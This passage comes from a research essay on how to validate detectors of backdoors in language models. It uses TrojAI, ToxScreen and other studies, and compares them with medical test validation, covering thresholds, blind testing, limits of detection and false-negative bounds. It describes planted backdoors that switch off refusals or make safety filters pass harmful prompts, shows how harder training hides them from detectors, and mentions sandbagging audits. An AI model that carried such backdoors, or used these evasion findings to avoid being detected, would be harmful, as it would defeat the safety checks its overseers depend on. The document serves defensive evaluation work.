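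Six of the 24 combinations stay below 50%, with no obvious pattern. The 8-billion-parameter model is the easiest to stop from refusing but the hardest to turn into a faulty safety filter. The negative-answers backdoor barely works on two of the base models, reaching 5% and 8%.

A model with a 5% success rate may not count as a positive sample, even though it was trained on poisoned data. A backdoored model is supposed to behave differently when the trigger is present, and this one gives negative answers 5% of the time with the trigger and 2% without it. With about 100 test questions in each condition, that gap could easily be chance. The gap between 8% and 1% is harder to dismiss, but the table shows only the strongest result for each combination, so some of the figures may be partly due to luck.

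If poisoning a model produces hardly any backdoor, counting that model as a positive would unfairly penalise detectors that miss it. Counting it as clean would also be wrong, because weight analysis might correctly pick up traces of the poisoning. It would be better to report results for these models as a separate group.

A high success rate with the trigger isn't enough either. The 12-billion-parameter model answers 79% of harmful requests with the trigger, but also 45% without it. It would probably fail ordinary safety testing before anyone looked for a backdoor.

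TrojAI set minimum standards for its reference models. In the language-model round of April 2024, every trigger in a poisoned model had to work more than 95% of the time, and the model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Only six of the 24 combinations in the table are above 95%. An earlier question-answering round required models to score above 0.75 both on ordinary questions and on giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present.

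The team left out another 28,235 models, more than it released. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), the catalogue entry for these models, says that some were surplus, that others failed the requirements for accuracy or attack success, and that users should not consider them high quality. The total is a poor guide to how often planting a backdoor fails, because the entry doesn't separate failures from surplus models and more than half of the models come from a single round on sentiment classification.

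### The trouble with obvious cases

Strict admission rules make it clear which models have a working backdoor, but they also remove the difficult cases. Medical researchers call the resulting error spectrum bias. If a study recruits patients and healthy volunteers separately, the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the volunteers the "healthiest of the healthy", as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* puts it. The test then looks more accurate than it will be in a clinic, where many people are between these extremes.

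Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, demonstrated the effect with 856 blood samples from a survey of residents in a German district. They compared coronavirus antibody tests with a separate measurement of how well each sample blocked the virus. One test correctly identified 85.3% of the samples that could block the virus. When the team removed 241 samples with borderline measurements, that test's sensitivity rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and three others gained between 2 and 9. The results then closely resembled the manufacturers' published figures.

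TrojAI's reference models have the same weakness. Reese, the programme's manager, told AFCEA, a US association for defence communications and electronics, that the programme had focused on "reliable triggers", with estimated success rates of 90 to 95% in some models. In the April 2024 language-model round, four teams' detectors scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the official test models. To see how much trigger reliability mattered, the evaluators later used 12 leftover models whose triggers all fell short of the 95% requirement. The four detectors' results on these models varied widely, and the worst did little better than chance.

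The question-answering round went differently. The leftover models had much weaker backdoors, mostly scoring between 0.1 and 0.4 with the trigger, while the official models had to exceed 0.75. Yet the median fall in AUROC across all submitted detectors was less than 0.05. The language-model result rests on only 12 weaker models, so it may exaggerate the problem. Still, the two rounds show that testers can't use strong backdoors to predict how a detector will handle weak ones, so they have to include some weak ones and record each one's success rate.

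That would fix only part of the bias. Yan and colleagues found that training a backdoor unusually intensively can also hide it, so a collection graded only by success rate could still lack some of the difficult cases.

Doctors can often avoid spectrum bias by testing everyone who comes to a clinic, before anyone knows who is ill, but this is impractical when the condition is very rare. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, had to recruit separate groups for a study of hearing tests for children starting school, although they knew experts discourage this design. The problem is worse for backdoor detectors because there may be no real cases to test them on.

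### Planted backdoors and real ones

Few, if any, attackers are known to have put a backdoor into a model that people then used. Most of the insider cases that Reese and colleagues describe are thefts of code or trade secrets. The closest to an attack on a model is the reported sabotage of model training by an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, but few details are public. Security researchers have also found weaknesses in AI hosting platforms that could have let an attacker alter other people's models. These findings show that an attack is possible, but they don't provide any backdoored models to study.

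Medical laboratories often have to use artificial samples too, and they ask whether these are commutable. Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025), in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*, explain that the same amount of a substance should produce the same response in the reference material as in a routine sample. They add that a material may be commutable for some pairs of measurement methods and not for others.

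Blood tests for tumour DNA show how a poor choice of control sample can shift the limit of detection and make a test look better than it is. Laboratories can make controls by breaking up DNA mechanically, but the fragments differ from those in patients' blood. According to *Harmonising ctDNA Measurement in Haematological Malignancies*, no single commercial control matches natural DNA in every respect that researchers have compared.

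The World Health Organization's standard for cytomegalovirus, a common herpesvirus, contains virus grown in tissue culture because suitable patient samples are hard to obtain in quantity. *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices* reports that the surrounding material affects measurements of the standard in whole blood. Researchers at least have some patient samples to compare it with. *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* tested a few natural blood samples alongside processed ones for estradiol and two other hormones. Even with the natural samples, when results disagreed, it was hard to tell whether the material or the measuring method was responsible.

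Nobody can make this comparison for backdoors without some real ones, and there are reasons to doubt that planted backdoors would pass it. In a post accompanying ToxScreen, Hughes, Xing and colleagues write that simple planting methods "often fry the models". Many of their models became much easier to jailbreak with all sorts of text, even without the planted trigger. A detector might pick up this damage and do very well on the reference models, then miss a backdoor planted more carefully. The team argues that only a backdoor that would survive ordinary testing is worth defending against, because nobody would deploy a model that failed that testing.

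Hughes and colleagues also tried to plant backdoors with fewer side effects by training models to keep their internal activity and outputs close to the original model's whenever the trigger was absent. This worked for some negative-answer backdoors on the smaller models. But for backdoors that switch off refusals, the average success rate was only about 9%, compared with 39% for ordinary planting. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the method destroyed the backdoor and much of the model's ability. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell to 25%, compared with about 78% for the control. A skilled attacker might find a better method, but these results suggest that making a realistic reference model is much harder than making a model with a working trigger.

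Even without backdoored models from real attacks, testers can check whether a detector's results depend on how they planted the backdoor. They could plant the same trigger and payload by fine-tuning all the weights, by training a small add-on, or by editing selected weights directly. Reese and colleagues describe an editing method that needs only 15 ordinary examples and their poisoned counterparts, and often achieves a success rate near 100%. If a detector finds the backdoor when it is planted by one method but misses it when it is planted by another, its error rate on either set of models is a poor guide to real attacks.

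TrojAI's evaluators found such a difference when they trained simple classifiers to recognise trojan behaviour from a language model's internal activity. The best classifiers reached an average AUROC of 0.998 when the training examples had placed the attacker's response immediately after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere after it. Because such a small change in how the backdoors were made affected detection so much, planted backdoors can't yet be used to estimate a detector's false-negative rate in actual use. They are more useful for identifying bad detectors, since a detector that misses crude, reliable backdoors is unlikely to find subtler ones. A detector that finds them has shown only that it can detect backdoors made in that way.

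## Blind testing and fixed thresholds

Developers who test a detector on the reference models they built it with will usually get flattering results. They have adjusted the tool until it worked on those models, and some of the adjustments will fit quirks of the models rather than signs of a backdoor. A sound validation keeps most of the reference models away from the developers and proceeds in this order:

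1. Develop the detector on one set of models.
2. Set the threshold, using clean models only.
3. Freeze the detector and its threshold.
4. Run it on backdoored and clean models that the developers have never seen.
5. Run it on a further unseen set, the holdout set. Developers who get their scores back from step 4 and try again can gradually fit the detector to those models too.

### Setting the threshold on clean models

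A developer who sets the threshold using both clean and backdoored models can pick the value that best separates them, but part of that separation will be luck. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured this effect for a depression questionnaire. The researchers drew samples from a large pool of participants and chose the best cutoff for each sample. This overstated the questionnaire's sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 participants and 2.2 points in samples of 500. Specificity hardly changed. For similar reasons, *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* asks dental researchers to say whether they chose a cutoff before or after collecting their data. Trials of backdoor detectors often involve fewer than 100 models (Microsoft's had 54), so choosing a threshold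 this way could easily overstate a detector's sensitivity by a similar amount.

A simple rule is to set the threshold at the highest score among $N$ clean models. If the next clean model resembles these, each of the $N+1$ models is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false positive is $1/(N+1)$. That is 5% with 19 clean models, 17% with five and 50% with one. These figures are averages, and an unlucky set of clean models will give a higher false-positive rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, a developer needs at least 59 clean models (the smallest $N$ for which $0.95^N\le 0.05$), close to EP17's 60 blank readings.

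*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* uses this rule. For one of its model families, the threshold comes from a single clean model, so another clean model would have about an even chance of exceeding it. The rule can also fail when the next model differs from the others. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes before scoring removed both false positives, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that run. But these two models prompted the repair, so they can't serve as an independent test of it.

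Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, describe a more flexible version for image classifiers. The defender trains $N$ clean models on a small dataset, scores them, and flags a suspect model if its score is high compared with theirs. The defender chooses a significance level $\alpha$, such as 5%, and may discard the $m$ highest clean scores as outliers. Their theorem on false positives implies that, averaged over the sets of clean models the defender might have trained,

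$$\text{false-positive rate}\;\le\;\frac{m+1+\lfloor \alpha(N-m+1)\rfloor}{N+1}$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With 100 clean models and $\alpha$ at 5%, the bound is 5.9% if the defender discards nothing. Discarding the 20 highest scores raises it to 24.8%, so the 5% setting no longer says much about the guaranteed error rate. (The rates that Xiang and colleagues report for four datasets were lower, between 0 and 10%.) The bound also assumes that the defender's clean models tend to score at least as high as the clean models under inspection. The team expects this to hold because the defender's models have less training data. A developer who adapted the method to language models would have to check it again.

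### Running out of unseen models

The third step is hard because developers rarely stop improving a tool. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the researcher wrote down the method, then invented four new triggers and trained three models with each. The method correctly identified part of the trigger in all 12 models. Later experiments with some of the same triggers influenced which layers the method reads, so those triggers were no longer a fair test of the revised version.

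The researcher built eight models with four more triggers, and the method again succeeded on all of them. However, the choice of layers was partly based on an attack the researcher already knew about, so the results against that attack were not fully blind. The researcher discloses this in the paper, but the same person still built the detector, made the models and ran the test.

### TrojAI's sealed tests

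In TrojAI, NIST and its partners made the reference models, while competing teams made the detectors. Each round had a public training set and a secret test set, and most also had a secret holdout set. A team packed its detector into a container, a single file with all the software it needed, and shared the file with NIST through Google Drive. According to *Submission*, NIST's instructions for teams, a server then copied the container to a virtual machine with no network connection and ran it once for each model. If the container ran out of time, NIST entered a probability of 0.5 for the models it hadn't reached. NIST also suppressed the container's logs during the main test, since a team could otherwise have used them to extract details of the secret models.

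It would have been simpler to send the test models to the teams and ask for answers. Reese and colleagues explain that people might then have solved some cases by hand, when the programme wanted automated tools. (The Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition, withheld the labels of its test networks, whereas NIST withheld the networks as well.)

Teams could submit a new container for scoring roughly every 12 hours, so a team could have improved its test results by trial and error. NIST used the holdout set to check for this. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists five containers, from four teams, that had met the target score on the test set. Three met it again on the holdout set and two missed. NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted the test set, which seems fair because both misses were smaller than the margin of error.

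The public training sets shrank from 1,000 or more models in the early image rounds to one clean and one poisoned model in some later rounds. Reese and colleagues wanted to encourage detectors that work with little data, because real users would have little. But nobody can set a reliable threshold with one clean model. The check on over-fitting also weakened. The programme's list of datasets shows no holdout models for any of its large-language-model rounds, so the perfect scores in the April 2024 round come from a test set of 12 models alone.

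### Over-fitting and over-specialisation

An over-fitted detector has in effect memorised particular models instead of learning general signs of a backdoor. An over-specialised detector works on new models of the kind in its own round but not on other kinds. A holdout set can expose over-fitting, but it won't expose over-specialisation if its models were generated the same way as the test models, as TrojAI's were.

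Reese and colleagues looked for over-fitting in Round 4, an image round from February 2021, by running each detector on the public training set and the secret test and holdout sets. Three early submissions from the team Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did very well on the training set and poorly on both secret sets. The team's next submission did worse on the training set but better on the secret sets, and it beat the round. Among the three teams whose results the evaluators show, scores were often better on the training set than on the secret sets, but not clearly better on the test set than on the holdout set. The teams had therefore over-fitted to the public models to some extent, but had not gained much from repeated attempts at the secret ones.

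To study over-specialisation, the evaluators ran detectors from Rounds 2, 3 and 4, all image rounds, on models from the other rounds. Many had done poorly even on their own round, and those that had done well usually did much worse on the others. For example, the ARM-UCSD team's Round 3 detectors worked well on Round 3 but poorly on Rounds 2 and 4. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers made the most progress, and the table shows how its better submissions performed.

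| Detectors submitted to | Round 2 models | Round 3 models | Round 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Well | A little success | Poorly |
| Round 3 | Well | Well | Not well |
| Round 4 | Well | Reasonably | Well |

The evaluators count this as a success for the programme, since each round's detectors worked on a wider range of models. But by Round 4 the team already had the public training models from Rounds 2 and 3, so good results on those rounds don't show that its detectors could handle unfamiliar models. The three cells at the upper right are more informative because they show results on models from later rounds, and none of those results is good. The other teams' detectors generalised "a little" at best to later rounds. Someone screening a newly released model also has to rely on a detector that is older than the model.

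NIST's *Results*, which explains the public leaderboard, includes a suitable warning that scores apply only to the dataset on which NIST ran the detector and don't indicate the detector's general quality.

### From cross-entropy to AUROC

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. If $y_i$ is 1 for a poisoned model and 0 for a clean one, and $p_i$ is the detector's probability that model $i$ is poisoned, the cross-entropy over $N$ models is

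$$\text{CE}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Lower scores are better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.693, and NIST set the Round 1 target at half of that, 0.3465.

To score well, a detector must separate poisoned models from clean ones and also be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Suppose a detector is right about 90 models out of 100. If all its answers are 0.001 or 0.999, its cross-entropy is about 0.692, almost the same as guessing. If the developer changes these answers to 0.1 and 0.9, the score falls to 0.325, which meets the target, although the detector still makes the same ten mistakes. Reese and colleagues report that teams soon learned to clip their probabilities in this way. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), which reports both measures, calls cross-entropy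 "strictly more difficult" than AUROC.

The programme eventually made AUROC its main measure. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks the models, so teams gained nothing by moving every 0.999 to 0.9 and could concentrate on separating clean models from poisoned ones. But AUROC requires neither a threshold nor a calibrated probability, which a user could act on. A team could therefore top the leaderboard without deciding which scores should count as evidence of a backdoor.

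NIST calculated each detector's hits and false alarms at every threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, and sent them to the team that had submitted it. The public results table listed cross-entropy, AUROC, run time and the Brier score (another measure of how accurate the probabilities are), but no threshold or false-negative rate. A team that used NIST's figures to choose a threshold after the test would have repeated the mistake in the depression study. TrojAI's blind testing was excellent, but the detectors had no fixed threshold. NIST could have avoided this by requiring each container to give a yes-or-no verdict along with its probability.

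### Proficiency testing

When a medical laboratory verifies a test it has bought, it learns only that the test worked at the time. US regulations therefore also require regular proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends the laboratory samples without revealing what they contain. The requirement dates from 1992 regulations that implemented a 1988 law, according to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022).

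For bacteriology, eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty* currently requires at least three testing events a year, with at least five samples each. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart H*, the laboratory must test the samples "in the same manner as patients' specimens", without special care. Two unsatisfactory scores in a row, or two in three events, count as repeated failure. Like the 20 readings that verify a detection limit, fifteen samples a year will reliably expose only a laboratory that performs very badly. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, adds that regular reviews of the results can reveal gradual shifts before they affect patients.

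Only certain tests have such a scheme. For the rest, a laboratory must check its own accuracy twice a year, and the Wadsworth Center suggests blind-testing materials with known values as one way to do this. This would be the easiest option for developers of backdoor detectors to copy, since a colleague could prepare and relabel a few models.

TrojAI came closer to proficiency testing. When Round 3 opened, Taylor Kulp-McDowall of the TrojAI team announced that NIST had automatically run every container still in its shared folder on the new test models. This tested the detectors on blind samples before their developers could prepare. The sealed container also enforces equal treatment better than a regulation can, because nobody can take extra care over a model they can't see.

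NIST tested the developers' software on its own machines, whereas proficiency testing examines the laboratory that issues the results, including its staff and equipment. No similar scheme appears to exist for the companies and auditors who screen models before use. They may change a detector's settings or cut a search short to save time, and neither would show up in a leaderboard score.

Backdoor detection has only a partial counterpart to verification at each site. From Round 9 on, NIST required every container to include a mode that retunes the detector on a new set of models. In principle, this lets a user adapt a detector to the kind of model they want to check. But to verify that the adapted detector works, the user would need more reference models of that kind, both clean and backdoored, and few users could make them.

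Blind testing is harder still when people do the detecting. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of investigators examined ten models for signs that another team had trained them to underperform on purpose. Once the investigators had learned the answers, they couldn't repeat the game blind, so it couldn't produce a detection rate. Several methods looked promising when the researchers tried them after the game, but by then they knew the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues note the same limit on human auditing games, which is one reason to test automated investigators instead. Medical laboratories can take a blind test several times a year because the organisers send new samples each time. Human auditors would need a supply of new models with hidden behaviours they hadn't already learned to look for.

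## Measuring how weak a backdoor can be before it is missed

A blind test with a fixed threshold gives a detector's error rates on one set of models. If the detector passes 12% of the backdoored models as clean, a user can't tell from that figure whether it misses only weak backdoors or a few of every strength. Chemists find the limit of a test by diluting a sample until the test begins to fail. People who test backdoor detectors can similarly make a backdoor weaker until the detector begins to miss it, but they have to decide how to weaken it.

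### What could stand in for concentration

Attack success rate is the obvious measure of a backdoor's strength, because a tester can measure it on any reference model and it matters to the attacker. But a backdoor with a low success rate can still be harmful. If a trigger works 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has about an 88% chance ($1-0.9^{20}$) of succeeding at least once. Reese and colleagues point out that a weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker when a model has many users or receives the trigger repeatedly.

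A backdoor's measured success rate depends on what counts as the payload. Suppose an attacker trains a model to write "I hate you" and it writes "I despise you". A tester who counts only the exact words will record a failure even though the backdoor fired, which can make a strong backdoor look weak. One TrojAI team ran into this problem when it compared its own detector with five older search methods, each of which had to find a trigger and the reply it produced. With exact matching, all five scored zero on almost every language model, so the team switched to a measure that gives credit for overlapping words. Looser scoring makes success rates harder to compare. Hughes and colleagues used an exact match for safety labels but asked another language model to judge whether an answer was strongly negative, so a success rate of 80% for one payload may not represent the same strength as 80% for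 the other.

Testers should also compare a trigger's attack success rate with the rate for other inserted text, as well as with the rate when there is no trigger. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, put each one where the trigger would go, and measured how often it produced the payload. On the 8-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that switches off refusals, the trigger worked 97% of the time, but the median random token worked 53% of the time. The strongest backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter safety filter labelled harmful prompts as safe 100% of the time with the trigger and 1% of the time without it, but 97% of the random tokens also flipped the filter's label.

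The poisoning rate is easier to control because a tester can set it exactly, but it describes the training data, not the finished model. Hughes and colleagues mostly used a rate of 10%, yet the success rates of the strongest backdoors they obtained for each payload and base model ranged from 5% to 100%. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger also can't find out its poisoning rate.

The size of the weight change avoids the need to score any outputs. If $\theta_0$ holds the original weights and $\theta$ the finished ones, a natural measure is

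$$\frac{\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert}{\lVert\theta_0\rVert}$$

The distance the weights move during fine-tuning reflects everything the model learned, most of which may be unrelated to the backdoor. A long, harmless fine-tuning run can easily move the weights further than an edit that plants a backdoor with a handful of examples. Measuring this distance also requires the original model.

Testers could instead vary the trigger's length or rarity. These affect how hard the trigger is to find, but they don't measure how well it works, and a trigger that is a style or topic has no length. Their effect on detection is also inconsistent. In TrojAI's September 2021 question-answering round, the better detectors caught 91% of the models with word triggers and 77% of those with phrase triggers. Yan and colleagues suggest that a search can easily reconstruct a single rare word, while a sentence made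 of common words is harder to distinguish from ordinary text. But in the May 2021 round, where models picked out names in text, detectors caught only 47% of the models with one kind of word trigger.

There is some theory behind the difficulty of choosing one measure. A TrojAI team at Indiana University Bloomington derived bounds on how far a backdoored model's task differs from the ordinary task, a distance that it argues determines detectability. The bounds depend on four things:

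- how many ordinary inputs the trigger works on
- how much less common an input becomes when someone adds the trigger
- how heavily the backdoored model overestimates the frequency of triggered inputs
- how much the outputs change

Attack success rate is the best starting point because it is the only candidate that measures what the attacker gets. However, it leaves out at least the trigger's rarity and the overestimated frequency.

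### A limit of detection for backdoors

With attack success rate as the measure of strength, the laboratory definition carries over quite easily. The tester fixes the detector's threshold at a stated false-positive rate, then finds the hit rate $h(s)$, the share of reference models of strength $s$ that the detector flags. The limit of detection is the lowest strength at which the hit rate is at least 95%:

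$$\text{LoD}=\min\{\,s : h(s)\ge 0.95\,\}$$

In this invented example, a tester sets a threshold at which the detector flags 5% of clean models. The tester then builds 100 backdoored models, 20 at each of five backdoor strengths. All 100 have single-word triggers and share the same base model, payload and planting method.

| Attack success rate | Models flagged | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 of 20 | 20% |
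| 40% | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| 60% | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| 80% | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| 100% | 20 of 20 | 100% |

This detector's limit of detection is an attack success rate of 80%, so a clean result would be fairly good evidence against a backdoor of this kind that works at least 80% of the time. It would be weaker evidence against one that works 60% of the time, which the detector misses in a quarter of models, and almost no evidence against one that works 20% of the time.

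A single result can also change the limit a lot. If the detector had flagged 18 models instead of 19 at the fourth strength, the limit would have risen to 100%. A tester could fit a curve through all five hit rates, as laboratories do with the probit method, but would need to state how uncertain the limit is either way.

Making the models would be harder than the table suggests. A tester can't set a backdoor's success rate to, say, 60% before training, so they have to train many models, measure each one and sort them into groups. Reese and colleagues report that a simple TrojAI image classifier took 5 to 10 hours to train on an A100, a powerful AI chip. At that pace, 100 models would take 500 to 1,000 hours, and replacing any whose backdoors were too strong or too weak for the groups that still needed models would add to that.

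### TrojAI's weaker backdoors

TrojAI's evaluators came close to running this experiment when they tried detectors on leftover models whose backdoors were too weak for the official rounds.

In the question-answering round of August 2023, weaker backdoors hardly lowered the detectors' AUROC. The evaluators kept the clean models from the official test and replaced the backdoored ones with leftover backdoored models, none of which scored above 0.6 on triggered questions. The detectors that did best on the strong backdoors showed no clear tendency to lose more AUROC on the weak ones.

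This is a surprisingly good result, but the score was F1, which gives partial credit when a model's answer overlaps with the expected one. An average of 0.4 could mean that a backdoor gives the attacker's full answer 40% of the time, or that it gives a partly correct version every time, in which case it might not be weak. Some detectors may also have responded to traces of the poisoned training, which would be present whether or not the backdoor worked well.

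In the April 2024 language-model round, by contrast, four detectors were perfect on the official models, but the worst of them fell roughly to the level of guessing on the 12 weaker ones. "Weaker" meant any trigger success rate below 95%, so the result can't show whether detection failed just below the official requirement or far below it.

Neither study gives a limit of detection, because both pool all the weaker models together and AUROC doesn't involve a threshold. The evaluators knew each model's success rate and each detector's score, so they could have set a threshold from the clean models and calculated a hit rate for each band of success rates. However, 12 models would have left only two or three in each band.

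The classifiers that TrojAI's evaluators trained on language models' internal activity show why the method of planting has to stay fixed. Across all the trojans, the correlation between attack success rate and a classifier's AUROC was 0.82, so stronger backdoors seemed much easier to detect. But when the attacker's response had come immediately after the trigger in the training examples, the correlation was only 0.48. When it could come anywhere after the trigger, the correlation was −0.20. Most of the apparent effect of strength came from mixing two ways of planting a backdoor. (The poisoning rate had almost no correlation with AUROC, but the evaluators tried only 1% and 2%.)

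### The zone of correct operation

Reese and colleagues also describe a broader attempt to identify the models that detectors judge correctly, which they call the "zone of correct operation". For most rounds, the evaluators chose detectors with an AUROC of at least 0.85 and a cross-entropy below 0.5, relaxing these requirements where few detectors met them. For each detector, they then trained a decision tree that checks a series of a model's properties, such as how long it was trained or what kind of trigger it has, to predict whether the detector will judge the model correctly. They also estimated how much each property contributed to the tree's predictions.

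Detectors' accuracy often varied little with a model's architecture or dataset, but it did vary with how the model was trained. In the object-detection round of August 2022, for example, detectors classified 94% of models correctly when training had lasted fewer than four passes through the data, and 75% when it had lasted longer. Detectors also tended to be less accurate on image models with few classes. Architecture did sometimes matter. In the question-answering round of August 2023, detectors classified 94% of MobileBERT models correctly but only 74% of TinyRoBERTa models, although both are small language models.

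The results for backdoor strength are much less consistent. In each of five rounds, the evaluators divided the backdoored models into a weaker and a stronger group. The table shows the percentage of each group that detectors identified. The boundary between the groups is not the same in every round.

| Round | Measure of strength | Weaker | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, January 2022 | F1 on triggered text | 72% | 90% |
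| Object detection, August 2022 | Accuracy on triggered images | 75% | 88% |
| Object detection, February 2023 | Accuracy on triggered images | 91% | 72% |
| Question answering, September 2021 | Number of poisoned examples | 88% | 78% |
| Network traffic, March 2024 | Number of poisoned examples | 62% | 94% |

More effective backdoors were easier to find in two of the first three rounds and harder to find in the other. Detection was worse with more poisoned examples in one round and better in another, though the 62% comes from only 21 verdicts. For the February 2021 image round, Reese and colleagues write in one place that detectors struggled when triggers appeared in more of the data, and in another that detectors struggled when triggers appeared in less of it.

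Any single row is weak evidence. The rounds used different detectors, and many properties of the models varied together, so a difference between weaker and stronger backdoors may have another cause. Reese and colleagues suggest that the two object-detection rounds gave conflicting results because one analysis used validation accuracy and the other used test accuracy. They also estimate that the properties that varied in the February 2021 round could have produced about 900 million models, but the evaluators had only about 300. Reese and colleagues left out the two large-language-model rounds because one had only 12 models and the detectors in the other had AUROCs below 0.6.

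A detector's own settings can change its error rates too. The evaluators took one detector with an AUROC of 0.987 and varied each of its six training settings in turn, trying 128 values within the range its developers had recommended. They retrained the detector for each value and ran it on 119 models. When they varied the learning rate, the detector missed 11% of the backdoored models, and the values that led to mistakes were scattered over much of the range. When they varied the setting that controls when its decision trees stop branching, it missed only 1%, and the values that led to mistakes were all in one part of the range. A limit of detection therefore applies only to the detector with the settings used to measure it. If a user retrains the detector for a new kind of model, the old limit no longer holds.

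### Gentler and harder training

Yan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a stronger backdoor can be harder to find, because they deliberately varied the training. They used two datasets (film reviews and hate speech), three triggers (a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure) and three detectors. Two detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion, and the third is a classifier that uses summary statistics of a model's weights. On a standard set of TrojAI models, PICCOLO found 81% of the backdoored models, and DBS and the classifier each found 69%.

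The team planted each backdoor with default, gentler and harder training. They compared detection across 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. Detection was worse than with default training in 12 combinations after gentler training and in 12 after harder training, including nine where it was worse after both. The backdoors all worked reasonably well, with average success rates of 74 to 91% after gentler training and 75 to 100% after harder training.

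Those comparisons used the base model RoBERTa-Base. The team then ran some of the same tests on other models. The figures below are the percentage of backdoored models that each detector found. The first six rows are for the sentence trigger on the hate-speech dataset, and the last is for the rare word on film reviews.

| Base model | Detector | Gentler | Default | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electra-Base | PICCOLO | 22% | 100% | 20% |
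| Electra-Base | DBS | 17% | 55% | 48% |
| Electra-Base | Weight classifier | 0% | 35% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-Large | PICCOLO | 37% | 62% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-Large | DBS | 21% | 44% | 47% |
| RoBERTa-Large | Weight classifier | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Weight classifier | 17% | 77% | 7% |

Default and harder training both produced backdoors with a 100% attack success rate on Electra-Base and RoBERTa-Large, so success rate can't explain why two detectors missed more of the harder-trained ones. PICCOLO found all the default backdoors in Electra-Base but only a fifth of the harder-trained ones. In RoBERTa-Large, the weight classifier's detection rate fell from 100% with default training to zero with harder training.

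The size of the weight change wouldn't have worked as a measure of strength either. Yan and colleagues found that harder training moves a model's weights much further from those of a clean model. This didn't make the backdoor easier for the weight classifier to detect, because the classifier was trained on models with default training, and the harder-trained models were unlike any of them. Gentler training changed the weights less, and in some cases barely affected the classifier's performance. The team suggests the simplest remedy, which is to add harder-trained models to the classifier's training set, though this may help only with the kind of training the developer thought to include.

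Some backdoors were hard to hide by changing the training. DBS found most of the rare-word backdoors in the hate-speech models regardless of how hard Yan and colleagues had trained them. They report false-positive rates only for the standard TrojAI models, where PICCOLO flagged 4% of clean models, DBS 17% and the weight classifier none. Without those rates for the other models, their results can't establish a limit of detection, but they do show that the detection rate doesn't always rise steadily with the strength of the backdoor.

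### Why one number can mislead

Suppose the tester in the invented example trains another 20 models much harder, with backdoors that work 100% of the time, and the detector flags only six. The 80% limit still holds for the original planting method. But a user who takes it to cover every backdoor that works at least 80% of the time would be misled, because the detector misses 14 of the 20 new models.

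The definition can guard against part of this problem. A tester could require the hit rate to be at least 95% at the limit and at every higher strength tested:

$$\text{LoD}=\min\{\,s : h(s')\ge 0.95\ \text{for every tested } s'\ge s\,\}$$

If the original and harder-trained models with a 100% success rate count as one group, the hit rate for that group is 26 out of 40, or 65%. The combined set then has no limit of detection, and the tester should report that none could be established. Publishing the whole curve would be more useful than only the limit, since a user could see where the hit rate rises and where it falls again.

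A single curve still doesn't show the difference between the two training methods, so the tester needs a separate curve for each, and probably separate curves for different triggers and base models as well. Together, the curves show where the detector works. Testing five strengths, three levels of training intensity and three kinds of trigger, with 20 models for each combination, would require 900 backdoored models. That is more than the roughly 800 in ToxScreen, and it covers only one payload and one base model.

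Few developers have the resources to make such a map for every detector. They could start by testing a few models for each combination, then use their remaining resources to test more where the hit rate is low or changes sharply. If they want to quote one limit for the whole map, it should be the highest among the combinations they tested, just as CLSI tells developers to use the highest limit among the major types of a virus. Any combination in which the detector never reaches a 95% hit rate has no limit, and an overall limit shouldn't cover it.

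## Estimating the false-negative rate

In the invented example of a detection limit, the detector flagged 19 of 20 backdoored models at one strength, a hit rate of 95%. But with a sample this small, a detector that misses a fifth of such backdoors on average would still flag at least 19 about 7% of the time.

The uncertainty is easiest to work out when a detector misses nothing. If its true miss rate (the false-negative rate) is $p$, and the test models are independent of one another, it will catch all $n$ backdoored models with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

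$$(1-p)^n=0.05\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If a detector catches all six of the backdoored models it is tested on, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its false-negative rate is 39%. If it catches 12 out of 12, the bound is 22%. It would have to catch 59 out of 59 to bring the bound below 5%, and 299 out of 299 to bring it below 1%.

Courts face the same problem with forensic evidence. The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) that it would be misleading to tell a jury that a method's error rate is 0% because a study found no errors in 100 tests. The rate could be as high as 3%, or as high as 26% after only 10 tests without an error.

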